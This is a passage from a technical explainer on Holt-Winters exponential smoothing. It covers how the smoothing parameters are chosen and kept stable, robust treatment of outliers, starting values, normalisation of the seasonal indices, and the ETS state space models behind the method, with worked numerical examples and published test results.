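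A large β also makes forecasts overshoot, because the method treats part of a sudden jump as a trend. If sales have been steady at 100 and jump to 120 for good, Holt's method with α = β = 0.5 produces successive forecasts of 100, 115, 123.8, 127.2 and 127.1 before falling back toward 120. With β = 0.1, the forecasts peak at 122.6.

Fitted models often adjust the trend very little. Hyndman, Akram and Archibald (2008), in *The admissible parameter space for exponential smoothing models*, fitted a version of the additive form to the logarithms of eight series, including Australian electricity production and Turkish construction permits. In all eight, the fitted models adjusted the trend by less than 1% of each forecast error, the level by between 5% and 52%, and the seasonal index by roughly 25% to 78%. The seasonal percentages may be higher than usual, because all eight series had visibly changing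 seasonal patterns.

### The season: one update a year

In a monthly series, the same value discounts old data much more slowly for γ than for α, because the method updates the level every month but each seasonal index only once a year. At 0.3, a weight halves after about 1.9 updates, which is 1.9 months for the level and 1.9 years for the December index. At 0.1, the figures are 6.6 months and 6.6 years.

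Five years of monthly data contain 60 updates of the level but only five of each seasonal index. With both smoothing parameters at 0.1, the starting level keeps a weight of 0.2% after five years, while each starting index keeps 59%. A value that lets the level adapt may therefore leave the seasonal pattern almost unchanged. If γ is large, however, an unusual December strongly affects the next December's forecast, and nothing corrects the index in between.

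The choice of α also limits how much the seasonal index can change. Each update adjusts the index by γ(1 − α) of the error, so the adjustment shrinks as α rises and is zero when α is 1. In Winters's published results for cooking utensils, every value of γ therefore gives the same error when α is 1. When α is 0, β has no effect because the level changes by exactly the old trend each period, so the newest change in the level contains no new information.

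### Fitted values of 0 and 1

Setting β to 0 keeps the starting trend in the forecast, just as setting γ to 0 keeps the starting seasonal indices. According to documentation on R-universe, a site that hosts software for the statistical language R, β = 0 gives a constant slope. If the starting trend is 5 units a month and β is 0, the forecast a year ahead is 60 units above the level, before any seasonal effect. To remove the trend, the forecaster must also set its starting value to 0. With α = 0, the level follows a straight line determined by its starting value and the starting trend.

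Setting α to its maximum of 1 makes the level equal to the latest seasonally adjusted observation. In a model without trend or seasonality, this gives the naive forecast. With β = 1, the trend is the latest change in the level. With γ = 1, each seasonal index uses only the most recent evidence for its position in the cycle, so it averages out none of the noise.

A smoothing parameter may be fitted as 0 because its component is constant, or because the component changes so little relative to the noise that updating it makes the forecasts worse. The fitted value also depends on the other components in the model. When Chatfield removed the seasonal indices from a model for the number of television licences, whose small seasonal pattern had disappeared after a few years, the fitted α rose from 0.3 to 0.8.

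### Fitting the parameters to past data

Forecasters usually choose the parameters that would have given the smallest one-step errors in the past. A program sets starting values for the components, picks trial values of α, β and γ, and runs the equations through the historical data. It ignores the errors from a run-in period, often the first two or three years, and adds up the squares of the later ones. Then it tries other parameters and keeps the set with the lowest sum. Without the run-in period, poor starting values would bias the choice toward large parameters, because these correct the starting values quickly.

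Many search programs start from a first guess and adjust the parameters until every small change makes the errors worse, but they can stop at values that are not the best overall. Gardner warns that, with a trend or seasonality, there may be several such stopping points, and he suggests starting from several different guesses. A grid search avoids this problem if the grid is fine enough. In steps of 0.1, a grid for the three parameters has 11³ = 1,331 combinations, which is little work for a modern computer.

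Gardner writes that there is "no longer any excuse for using arbitrary parameters". Chatfield also advised against guessing them, and his fitted values often lay far from the "typical" ones in the literature. Gardner cites a study of 261 telecommunications series in which refitting the parameters for every forecast worked best. That study used methods without a seasonal component, and Gardner doubts whether the result extends to less regular series.

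Winters chose the parameters that minimised one-step errors, even though a firm may need forecasts for several months. He also tried weighting the errors one, two and three months ahead by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This led to about the same parameters, so he kept the simpler one-step criterion. His check did not cover forecasts a year ahead, where errors in the trend matter far more.

Some researchers have let the parameters change automatically so that the method reacts faster after a large error, with inconsistent results. One version sets α equal to the latest absolute percentage error, with a maximum of 1. Gardner reports that its inventors obtained the best results published up to then on the M1 forecasting competition data. In a later test on the M3 competition data, the same version was the worst of the exponential smoothing methods compared, and Gardner found no explanation for the difference.

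### Squared, absolute or percentage errors

The choice of error measure can matter a great deal in principle. Suppose a product sells 40, 100 and 220 units in three months, and one number must serve as the forecast for all three. The mean, 120, minimises the squared errors, and the median, 100, minimises the absolute errors. A forecast of 40 minimises the percentage errors, because a miss of 60 units is a 150% error when sales are 40 but only a 27% error when they are 220. Fitting by percentage errors therefore favours forecasts that are too low and parameters that do well in slack months.

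The choice of error criterion usually has little effect on the smoothing parameters. Chatfield refitted models to seven economic series by minimizing mean absolute error instead of squared error, and the change made virtually no difference. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, compared five criteria on 1,001 series: squared, absolute, percentage and cubed errors, and the median percentage error. For simple exponential smoothing, the average percentage error on later data was about 17% with every criterion.

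Holt's trend method was the exception. When Makridakis and Hibon fitted it by squared errors, its average percentage error was 8.7% one period ahead and 33.6% eighteen periods ahead. With the median criterion, the errors were 9.5% and 50.0%. The median ignores the size of the worst misses, so fitting by it can produce a trend that is sometimes badly wrong. They did not test Holt-Winters itself, and they removed the seasonal pattern from seasonal series before fitting.

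Choosing the parameters that minimize squared errors is a reasonable default, especially for series with a trend. Gardner prefers absolute errors when the data contain outliers, but he recommends trying both.

### Winters's test of 1960

Winters tested the multiplicative form on three products. For a cooking utensil made by Wearever, he used seven years of monthly sales from the central warehouse to dealers. For one colour and can size of Pittsburgh Plate Glass paint, he used five years of two-monthly sales. For the prefabricated houses of Admiral Homes, he used seven years of monthly counts of cellars dug in one area.

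Winters used the first three years of each monthly series, and the first two years of the paint series, to set the starting values. He then moved through the remaining years one period at a time, forecasting the next period, recording the error and updating the components. This gave 48 forecasts each for the utensil and the cellars, and 18 for the paint.

For the utensil, an IBM 650 computer tried all 216 combinations of α, β and γ using the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The best combination was α = 0.2, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6, with a root mean squared error of 487 units. A search in steps of 0.1 reduced the error to 479 units, with α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and γ at either 0.5 or 0.6. The best values were α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.4 for paint, and α = 0.4, β = 0 and γ = 0 for cellars.

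He compared these results with those of two simpler methods. One averaged the last two periods, and the other multiplied the average of the last year by a seasonal factor.

| Root mean squared error | Utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt-Winters, best parameters for each series | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |
| Holt-Winters, α = 0.2, β = 0.1, γ = 0.4 for all | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |
| Last year's average times seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
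| Average of the last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |

The zero smoothing parameters for cellars puzzled Winters at first. He expected such values for very noisy data, but the cellars had the smallest errors relative to their average, at 26%, compared with 31% for the utensil and 38% for paint. He reasoned that their trend and seasonal pattern hardly changed, so the starting estimates remained accurate and updating them could only add noise.

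The second row, which uses one common set of parameters for three different products, is better evidence than the top row, where Winters fitted the parameters to the same forecasts he scored. The common set beat both rival methods on all three products. But Winters also chose that set after seeing the results, and its lead over the better rival was only 3.5% for the utensil and 1.8% for cellars. The 12% lead for paint is more convincing, but it comes from only 18 forecasts.

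Luck in choosing the exact values probably played a small part, because the errors change little near the minimum. For the utensil, several nearby combinations came within 2% of the best. Two other common sets, with α at 0.2 or 0.3 and γ at 0.3 or 0.4, also beat both rivals on all three products. A firm with thousands of products could therefore use the same parameters for a whole class of them, but the loss of accuracy would vary by product. The common set raised the error by 3% for the utensil and by 17% for cellars.

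Errors can grow very large away from the minimum, even when every parameter is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the utensil's error was 520 at β = 0.2, 598 at 0.4, 877 at 0.6, 3,592 at 0.8 and 20,850 at 1.

### Why the range from 0 to 1 is not a safety limit

Most programs restrict all three parameters to values between 0 and 1, so that each update is an ordinary weighted average. Some programs instead report the share of the forecast error that is added to each component. The usual limits then become β < α and γ < 1 − α, as in *Estimation and model selection*, a section of a forecasting textbook. If such a program prints 0.3, 0.03 and 0.07, the parameters in the equations above are α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.1.

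The influence of old observations on the forecasts must fade, which can happen even when a smoothing parameter lies outside the range from 0 to 1. In simple exponential smoothing, the weights α(1 − α)ʲ on past observations shrink in size whenever α lies between 0 and 2. With α = 1.5, the weights are 1.5, −0.75, 0.375 and so on. The forecast then goes beyond the latest observation by half of the last forecast error, which can make sense if one rise tends to follow another.

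Nor is the range sufficient once there is a seasonal component. For the additive form, Hyndman and colleagues derive a condition from the three shares of the error, a = α, b = αβ and c = γ(1 − α). Every solution λ of the following equation, including complex ones, must have a size below 1:

λᵐ⁺¹ + (a + b − 1)λᵐ + b(λᵐ⁻¹ + … + λ²) + (b + c − 1)λ + (1 − a − c) = 0

Each solution describes a pattern that the equations multiply by λ every period, so the pattern grows if the size of λ is above 1. For monthly data with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, this growth is avoided only while β is below about 0.51. The limit is only a guide for the multiplicative form, which Winters used, but his errors began to grow rapidly at about that point. A trend that reacts too strongly overshoots, and the seasonal indices carry part of the overshoot into the forecasts a year later, so the swings build up.

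Any values between 0 and 1 in the equations above are safe for quarterly data, but not always for monthly data. Archibald's *Parameter space of the Holt-Winters’ model* (1990) found that, in a sample of 406 monthly series, reasonable fitting procedures for the multiplicative form sometimes produced parameters outside the additive form's stable region. Observations from the distant past then affected the forecasts much more than recent ones, and the forecasts were poor. Restricting the search to part of the stable region improved them.

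Gardner notes that trouble usually occurs when a parameter is close to 0 or 1, or when β or γ is larger than α. The second sign is only a reason to check, since β or γ was also larger than α in Winters's best parameters for the utensil and the paint. A direct check is to raise one old observation by a unit, rerun the method with the same parameters and see how much the forecast changes. If a change to an observation from five years ago affects the forecast more than the same change to one from last month, the parameters are unsuitable.

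Even with safe parameters, the initial split between the level and the seasonal indices permanently affects later estimates of both. Adding 10 to the level and subtracting 10 from every additive index leaves all forecasts unchanged, so forecast errors can't be used to check whether the split is right. Hyndman and colleagues therefore call the seasonal equations unstable for all parameter values, but "forecastable" when the condition above holds.

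### Outliers and the robust version

A single outlier harms the forecasts because it pushes the components away from their proper values and can distort the fitted parameters.

Goodwin gives the example of a month with a forecast of 400 units and actual sales of 700, when errors normally have a standard deviation of 30. With the additive form and α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, the error of 300 raises the level by 90, the trend by 9 and the seasonal index by 63. If the cause was a one-off promotion, next month's forecast is 99 units too high. The increase in the index also adds 63 units to the forecast for the same month a year later, as if the promotion would be repeated.

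Squaring the errors gives the largest ones so much weight that it distorts the choice of parameters. After an isolated outlier, a large α produces further large errors, while a small α lets the forecasts recover quickly. The search therefore tends to choose small parameters, which make the forecasts respond too slowly to real changes in the rest of the series.

Gelper, Fried and Croux (2010), in *Robust Forecasting with Exponential and Holt–Winters Smoothing*, proposed a remedy that leaves the updating equations alone and changes the observation before it enters them. If σ is the current estimate of the usual size of the errors, the cleaned observation is

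- yₜ, if the error is no larger than 2σ in either direction
- the forecast plus 2σ, if yₜ is above that range
- the forecast minus 2σ, if yₜ is below it

In Goodwin's example, the cleaned figure is 400 + 60 = 460. The level then rises by 18, the trend by 1.8 and the index by 12.6, so next month's forecast is about 20 units too high instead of 99.

The rule works only if outliers cannot inflate σ. Gelper and colleagues therefore update σ with a function that stops growing once an error exceeds 2σ. With their settings, no single observation can raise σ by more than about 14%. They use the same function to choose the smoothing parameters, so every error beyond a certain size counts equally.

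They tested the method on 1,000 simulated series of each kind, all with a trend but no seasonal pattern. In the series with outliers, about 5% of the noise terms were replaced with values typically about 20 times the normal size. The table gives the mean squared one-step forecast error for standard Holt smoothing, a simpler cleaning rule based on local regression lines, and the robust method.

| Simulated data | Standard | Regression cleaning | Robust |
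|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 1.76 | 1.84 | 1.86 |
| Outliers in both directions | 7.00 | 2.43 | 2.10 |
| Upward outliers only | 32.26 | 10.34 | 2.21 |

The robust method's error was about 6% higher than the standard method's when there were no outliers and 93% lower when all the outliers were upward. As expected, upward outliers reduced the average fitted α of the standard method from 0.36 to 0.14, but that of the robust method only from 0.39 to 0.37.

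In their seasonal example, a monthly series of telephone extensions in an area of Canada, a price promotion produced two huge values just before the forecast period. Over the next five months, the mean squared error was 2,423 for standard Holt-Winters, 174 with regression cleaning and 37 for the robust version. Robust methods help most when outliers come immediately before the forecasts, so the typical gain is probably much smaller.

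The robust version adapts slowly to real changes because it cannot immediately distinguish an outlier from the first month of a new level. If sales without trend or seasonality rise permanently by 300 units, with σ = 30 and α = 0.3, the standard method's forecast is still 35 units too low after six months. The robust method treats all six months as outliers, and its forecast is still about 124 units too low. A genuine change in the seasonal pattern can take even longer to show up in the forecast, because each seasonal index is updated only once a year. If the forecaster knows the reason for a jump, such as a new large customer, it is better to reset the level by hand.

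## Starting values and the balance of the seasonal indices

Holt-Winters needs starting values for the m + 2 numbers it stores, or 14 for monthly data, before its first update. If the seasonal indices must average 0 (or 1 in the multiplicative form), only 13 of these values can be chosen freely, because any eleven indices determine the twelfth.

### How long a poor start lasts

A mistake in a starting index lasts much longer than one in the starting level, because the method corrects each index only once per cycle. Suppose the starting index for December is 50 units too high in the additive form, with α = 0.3. Each December, the update removes a share γ(1 − α) of what remains of the mistake. With γ = 0.4, that share is 28%, and about 10 of the 50 units remain after five Decembers. With γ = 0.1, it is 7%, and about 35 units remain.

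Winters regarded this as a real problem because the parameters that forecast best in his tests were fairly small.

### First-year averages

The simplest way to set the starting values needs one year of data. Oracle's *Holt-Winters’ Additive Seasonal Smoothing* uses a single level for the whole first cycle and a trend of 0, and each period's index is its observation minus that level. The first forecast is for period m + 1.

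A quarterly series without noise shows what goes wrong. Its true indices are −20, 0, 30 and −10, and its level rises by 2 units a quarter:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 66 | 88 | 120 | 82 | 89 |
| Second year | 74 | 96 | 128 | 90 | 97 |

With the first-year average as the level, the indices are −23, −1, 31 and −7. They include some of the year's growth, which makes the first quarter look weaker and the fourth stronger than they are. The forecast for the next first quarter is 89 − 23 = 66, the same as last year's value. Until the first update, a zero-trend start always gives the seasonal naive forecast, which here is too low by a year's growth, or 8 units.

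A second year of data makes it possible to estimate the trend. In a version described in Research tips' *Initializing the Holt-Winters method*, the trend is the average change from each period to the same period a year later, divided by m. This gives the correct value of 2 in the example. But the level is still the first-year average, which is the mid-year level, and the indices still contain growth, so the next forecast is 89 + 2 − 23 = 68 instead of 74. For monthly data with a trend of 5 units, the same two faults would make the first January forecast 55 units too low. According to Research tips, the recipe is good in most cases but occasionally unreliable for short, noisy series.

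### Winters's averages and second pass

Winters removed the growth before he calculated the seasonal factors. For n starting periods, his recipe for the multiplicative form runs as follows:

1. Calculate the average sales per period for each year.
2. Set the trend b to the last year's average minus the first year's, divided by n − m, the number of periods between the middles of those two years.
3. Set the level to the first year's average.
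4. Divide each sales figure by that year's average minus ((m + 1)/2 − j)b, where j is the position in the year. This adjusts the average for growth, so that early periods have a lower ordinary level than late ones.
5. Average the resulting factors for each position in the cycle, for example all the Januaries.
6. Rescale the factors so that they add up to m.

In the quarterly example, the adjustment in step 4 gives the true levels, which are 86, 88, 90 and 92 for the first year and 94, 96, 98 and 100 for the second. Subtracting them from the data, as the additive form requires, recovers the indices −20, 0, 30 and −10 exactly.

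The level in step 3 is less accurate. Winters used it as the level just before the first period, but in the example that level is 84, not 89. He then ran the updating equations through the starting years once without recording forecast errors, and began forecasting with the level, trend and factors left at the end. This second pass removes nearly all the error in the level unless α is very small.

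The second pass changes the seasonal factors less. With three starting years and γ = 0.1, each factor after the second pass weights the three years at about 32%, 33% and 34%, almost the same as the simple average in step 5. With γ = 0.4, the weights are about 22%, 31% and 47%. So when γ is small, the quality of the factors depends on the averaging, and more starting years help more than a second pass does. Averaging also reduces the error caused by an unusual first year, such as the one in a series of lime prices.

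### Regression and decomposition

Some programs fit a straight line to the early data and use its slope as the starting trend. This slope can be badly wrong if the data still contain the seasonal pattern. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Winters' Method* uses only the first cycle for the level and trend. In its monthly example, the line through the first twelve values falls by 26.1 units a month because the total for the first six months is more than twice that for the last six. But the yearly average rises from 432 to 676 in the second year, or about 20 units a month, so the starting trend has the wrong sign.

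More years of data reduce this bias but do not remove it. In the quarterly example, where the true trend is 2, a line fitted to the raw data has a slope of 8 after one year, 3.4 after two and 2.6 after three. Research tips calls the approach "a very poor method", even with three or four years of data.

The remedy is to estimate the trend and season together. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Winter's Method* includes, as one option, a regression with one shared slope and a separate intercept for each position in the cycle. The slope is the starting trend, the average of the intercepts is the starting level, and each index is its intercept minus that average. For the quarterly data, the intercepts are 64, 84, 114 and 74. Their average, 84, is the correct level just before the first quarter, and the indices are again −20, 0, 30 and −10.

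Research tips recommends decomposition instead, which does not require the trend to be a straight line while the indices are being estimated:

1. Smooth the first two or three years with a moving average one cycle long, which cancels the season.
2. Subtract the smoothed values from the data, or divide by them in the multiplicative form, and average the results for each position in the cycle to get the indices.
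3. Remove these indices from the original data.
4. Fit a straight line to the seasonally adjusted data, and take its intercept as the level and its slope as the trend.

Both methods give starting values for the time before period 1, so the program can calculate one-step errors for the first year too. These errors look better than real forecast errors would, because the starting values already contain information from that year.

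### Estimating the starting values with the parameters

A program can also treat these values as first guesses and adjust them together with the smoothing parameters until the forecasts best fit the past data. The first guesses then matter less, but the program has more numbers to estimate. For monthly data with a damped trend, Gardner counts 17, made up of 13 starting values and four parameters.

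In the additive form, every one-step error is a linear function of the starting values once α, β and γ are fixed. A regression can therefore find the best starting values directly, so the search only has to cover the smoothing parameters. Research tips credits De Livera, Hyndman and Snyder with this approach.

Joint estimation uses the whole series, so an early outlier has less influence than it would on first-year averages. With a short series, however, it can overfit by adjusting the starting indices to match noise, and when γ is small, those indices affect the forecasts for years.

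### Why two cycles are a bare minimum

A single seasonal cycle is not enough to separate the trend from the seasonal pattern. The first-year quarterly figures 66, 88, 120 and 82 fit a trend of 0 with indices of −23, −1, 31 and −7 as well as they fit a trend of 2 per quarter with indices of −20, 0, 30 and −10. One more observation would be enough to calculate the trend, but the result would depend on a single pair of first quarters.

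A trend estimated from a single pair of months is unreliable when the data are noisy. If the noise in monthly data has a standard deviation of 30 units, a trend estimated from two consecutive Januaries has a standard error of about 3.5 units a month, or 42 units in a forecast a year ahead. Using all twelve pairs of months in two full years reduces these errors to about 1 and 12 units.

R Documentation's *Holt-Winters Filtering* also requires at least two starting cycles when the program finds the starting values itself, and SAP lists two season lengths as the minimum for its model with trend and season. With two years of monthly data, a moving average has no values for the first six and last six months, so each index comes from a single month. A third year doubles the number of months behind each index.

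| Recipe | Data for the starting values | First one-step forecast |
|---|---|---|
| First-year averages, zero trend | One cycle | Second cycle |
| First-year averages, trend from two years | Two cycles | Second cycle |
| Winters's averages and second pass | Two or three cycles | After the starting years |
| Regression with separate intercepts | Two cycles or more | First period |
| Decomposition | Two or three cycles | First period |
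| Joint estimation | The whole fitting period | First period |

Two cycles are enough to start the method but not to choose γ. If the starting indices come from the first year, the second year's forecasts use them unchanged, so two years of data contain no evidence about how fast the indices should change. The edX course slides *Exponential Smoothing with Seasonality* also recommend separate data for starting, fitting and testing. For a monthly series, this suggests four or five years: two for the starting values, one or two for fitting and one for testing.

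A series with several seasonal cycles, such as hourly data with daily and weekly patterns, needs a set of starting indices for each cycle. Trull, García Díaz and Troncoso address this problem in *Initialization Methods for Multiple Seasonal Holt-Winters Forecasting*.

### Tests of starting values

Wongoutong (2021), in *Improvement of the Holt-Winters Multiplicative Method*, compared three sets of starting values on ten quarterly series of 49 to 72 observations, including visitors to New Zealand, motel occupancy and beer sales. Wongoutong ran every combination of the smoothing parameters α, β and γ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, rather than fitting them. This gave 1,000 runs per series for each set of starting values.

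| Starting values | Level and trend | Seasonal indices | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Simple averages | First year only | 5.59% |
| Hansun's | Weighted averages | First year only | 5.64% |
| Wongoutong's | Weighted averages | Decomposition | 4.83% |

The figure for the standard values is the mean of the ten results Wongoutong lists, although the paper prints it as 5.70%. The new starting values had the lowest average error on all ten series, 5% to 29% lower than the standard ones.

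Better seasonal indices explain almost all of the gain. Hansun's weighted averages changed only the level and trend, and they hardly affected the error. The error fell when Wongoutong kept Hansun's level and trend but replaced the indices. The advantage also tended to grow toward the end of the list of combinations, where α is largest. This fits the updating equations, in which a large α leaves the indices almost unchanged.

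The size of the gain is less certain. Wongoutong describes no separate test period and does not restrict the decomposition to the early years. If the decomposition covered the whole series, the starting indices contained information from the quarters they helped to forecast. The averages also include many combinations of smoothing parameters that no forecaster would choose, such as α = β = γ = 1. With fitted parameters and a proper test period, the difference could be much smaller.

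Starting values made little difference in an earlier and much larger test. Makridakis and Hibon's comparison of fitting criteria on 1,001 series also tried starting values from least squares, from simple rules based on the first observations, and even of zero. Gardner reports that average accuracy on later data was about the same each time. The study left out seasonal methods, so this result covers only the level and trend, not the seasonal indices. The two studies' results therefore agree where they overlap, and a forecaster with limited time should spend it on the indices.

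### Why the indices lose their balance

Forecasters normally start the additive indices at an average of 0 and the multiplicative ones at an average of 1. Winters did this so that the factors would move sales between seasons without changing the average level. But each update changes just one index, so the average of the indices drifts.

In the earlier additive example, the first update left a level of 106, a trend of 2.8 and indices of −18.4, 0, 30 and −10. The indices now add up to 1.6, an average of 0.4. To normalise them, one subtracts 0.4 from each index and adds 0.4 to the level:

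| | Level | Trend | Indices | Forecast, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As updated | 106 | 2.8 | −18.4, 0, 30, −10 | 108.8 |
| Indices and level corrected | 106.4 | 2.8 | −18.8, −0.4, 29.6, −10.4 | 108.8 |
| Only the indices corrected | 106 | 2.8 | −18.8, −0.4, 29.6, −10.4 | 108.4 |

The first two rows give the same forecasts at every horizon, and continue to do so after later updates.

The drift is usually slow. Each one-step error e moves the average index by γ(1 − α)e/m, or 0.4 × 0.5 × 8/4 = 0.4 in the example. For monthly data with α = γ = 0.3 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 units, a typical step is about 0.5 units. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so after five years the average is typically about 4 units from zero.

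### Correcting the indices without changing the forecasts

Many programs normalise the indices but leave the level alone, as in the third row of the table. Lawton examined this practice in *How should additive Holt–Winters estimates be corrected?* (1998). According to Gardner's account, Lawton found that the uncorrected additive method estimates the trend correctly but gives biased estimates of the level and the indices. The two biases offset each other in the forecasts. Correcting the indices alone removes one bias and leaves the other, so the forecasts are wrong until later updates adjust the level. In one of Lawton's examples, this made the forecasts much worse than not normalising at all.

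Correcting only the indices is harmless if the program does it after every observation. Each correction then lowers the next forecast by a fixed share of the latest error, which has the same effect as a slightly smaller correction to the level. In the example, the program would in effect correct the level by 45% of the error instead of 50%. It can compensate by choosing a larger α when it fits its parameters. McKenzie therefore concluded in *Renormalization of Seasonals in Winters' Forecasting Systems* that normalising after every observation is never necessary in the additive form. But a once-a-year correction removes a year's drift from all the forecasts at once, and no choice of parameters can offset that.

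For the multiplicative form, two published sets of correction equations gave forecasts that differed from each other and from those of the standard method. Archibald and Koehler (2003), in *Normalization of seasonal factors in Winters’ methods*, found a correction that leaves the forecasts unchanged. It divides each seasonal factor by the average of the factors and multiplies the level and the trend by that average. The trend has to change too, because the forecast is the sum of level and trend multiplied by the seasonal factor.

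In the earlier multiplicative example, the factors after the update are 0.8157, 1.0, 1.3 and 0.9, with an average of 1.0039. The correction changes them to 0.8125, 0.9961, 1.2949 and 0.8965. It also raises the level from 107.25 to 107.67 and the trend from 3.05 to 3.06. The forecast for the second quarter is still 110.3.

For the additive form, Archibald and Koehler derived a running total of the drift, which a program can use to normalise the values at any time. In the equations used here, the total grows by γ(1 − α)e/m each period. Gardner gives γe/m, which is correct for the variant that calculates the seasonal index from the expected level. A program that stores all m indices can average them instead of using either formula. Any such routine can be tested by comparing the forecasts immediately before and after the correction, which should be identical.

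### When normalisation matters

A firm that only wants point forecasts can leave the additive indices uncorrected. Gardner was more cautious about the multiplicative form, because some correction rules change its forecasts and nobody had compared their accuracy. But Archibald and Koehler's result means that omitting their correction does not harm the forecasts, so the missing rescaling in the program that Chatfield examined probably did not make its forecasts "blow up".

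Normalisation matters when someone interprets the components. If the multiplicative factors have drifted to an average of 1.05, a level of 100 means average sales of 105, and a manager who compares levels across products will underestimate this product's sales by about 5%. The same drift affects seasonal adjustment, which subtracts the additive index from the data or divides the data by the multiplicative one, as *Normalizing Seasonal Components* (2008) explains. Dividing by factors that average 1.05 makes the adjusted figures about 5% too low.

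Errors of this size seem to be uncommon. Gardner reports that Archibald and Koehler tested the standard additive method on 401 monthly series from the M1 competition and found components more than 5% off in 12 of them. They still recommend normalising every period, which takes almost no computing time. Normalising also prevents mistakes when a forecaster replaces a product's indices by hand, for instance with the average pattern of a product group. If the old indices did not average 0 or 1 but the new ones do, the level still contains the offsetting error, and every forecast shifts by that amount.

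## Statistical models, damped trends and prediction intervals

The updating equations give one number for each future period. In the quarterly example, the additive forecast five quarters ahead is 120 units, but a firm deciding how much spare stock to hold also needs to know whether sales of 90 would be a surprise. The equations specify how to correct the components after an error, but not how large errors usually are, whether they grow with the level, or whether one error helps to predict the next. A prediction interval, which is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability such as 95%, requires assumptions about all three.

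A statistical model supplies these assumptions. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* describes the smoothing methods as algorithms that produce point forecasts, and the models behind them as random processes that produce the same point forecasts and a full forecast distribution. The models came decades after the methods. *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) names two papers, from 1997 and 2002, as the key steps towards a framework with likelihoods, prediction intervals and model selection.

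### The additive form as a model

The models are called ETS, for error, trend and season. The one that matches the additive form has an additive error, an additive trend and an additive season, so its label is ETS(A,A,A):

yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋ₘ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + β′εₜ

sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ + γ′εₜ

The errors εₜ are independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance σ². Before period t, the best forecast of yₜ is the sum of the first three terms, so εₜ is simply the one-step error eₜ. The other equations are then the error corrections of the additive form, provided that

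β′ = αβ and γ′ = γ(1 − α)

With the same starting values, the model and the method therefore have the same level, trend and indices after every observation. They also give the same forecasts further ahead, because the model's future errors average 0. Its expected level rises by bₜ each period, so its expected value h periods ahead is ℓₜ + hbₜ plus the seasonal index. In the quarterly example, the method's α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.4 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 in the model.

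A single random error drives all the components. Earlier models gave each component its own error, but Gardner reports that researchers never found a model of that kind for the multiplicative form. In *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*, Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995) solved this problem by using a single error.

### The multiplicative form as a model

In ETS(M,A,M), the error is a share of the forecast, so εₜ = 0.1 means that sales were 10% above it:

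yₜ = (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)sₜ₋ₘ(1 + εₜ)

ℓₜ = (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)(1 + αεₜ)

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + β′(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)εₜ

sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ(1 + γ′εₜ)

The one-step error, in the units of the data, is eₜ = (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)sₜ₋ₘεₜ. Substituting it gives level and trend corrections of αeₜ/sₜ₋ₘ and αβeₜ/sₜ₋ₘ, as in the multiplicative form.

The seasonal correction in the model differs slightly from Winters's, which divided the observation by the new level, ℓₜ, rather than the expected level, ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁. Converting γ removes this difference in the additive form but not in the multiplicative form, because there Winters's correction to the index equals the model's divided by 1 + αεₜ. In the quarterly example, where sales were 10.3% above the forecast, the new first-quarter index is 0.8157 by Winters's equation and 0.8165 by the model's, giving next first-quarter forecasts of 97.4 and 97.5.

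The gap widens when the errors and α are both large. If α is 0.8 and sales are 60% below the forecast, Winters's correction is almost twice the model's. Gardner reports that Koehler, Snyder and Ord showed in 2001 that the difference is small as long as all three smoothing parameters are below about 0.3. They also warned that the model's seasonal indices can become negative unless the forecast errors vary much less than the data. If γ′ is no larger than 1, the equation for sₜ can produce a negative index only after a negative observation, so this is mainly a risk when simulating from the model, not when applying it to sales. Holt used the model's version of the update in 1957, and Winters later replaced it.

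A model with multiplicative seasonality can have either additive or multiplicative errors. R-universe lists two models for every smoothing method, one with each type of error. With the same parameters, the two models give the same point forecasts but different prediction intervals. Suppose the level is 100 and the seasonal indices for the best and worst quarters are 1.3 and 0.8. If the relative error has a standard deviation of 10%, the one-step forecast error has a standard deviation of 13 units in the best quarter and 8 in the worst. With an additive error, the standard deviation is the same in both quarters.

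Koehler, Snyder and Ord (1999), in *Forecasting Models and Prediction Intervals for the Multiplicative Holt-winters Method*, consider choosing the right error structure essential. One of their methods, as Gardner describes it, correlates the size of past errors with the level and trend, with the seasonal indices, and with the product of the two, then chooses the structure with the highest correlation. The method worked well on simulated series, but Gardner found no results for real data.

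### The relation to ARIMA

ARIMA models, the main statistical alternative, first difference a series, which means replacing each value by its change from an earlier one. They then explain the differences by past values and past errors. Simple exponential smoothing has a short ARIMA equivalent, which SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives as

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = εₜ − (1 − α)εₜ₋₁

The additive form needs two rounds of differencing. Let wₜ be the change since the previous period minus the same change one cycle earlier. The ETS(A,A,A) equations then imply

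wₜ = εₜ + (α + β′ − 1)εₜ₋₁ + β′(εₜ₋₂ + … + εₜ₋ₘ₊₁) + (β′ + γ′ − 1)εₜ₋ₘ + (1 − α − γ′)εₜ₋ₘ₋₁

For monthly data, this equation contains 13 past errors, but only three parameters determine their coefficients, and the ten errors from lags 2 to 11 all have the same coefficient, β′. The Box-Jenkins procedure looks for a model with few terms, so an analyst following it would be unlikely to arrive at this equation. Gardner makes the same point about most seasonal equivalents.

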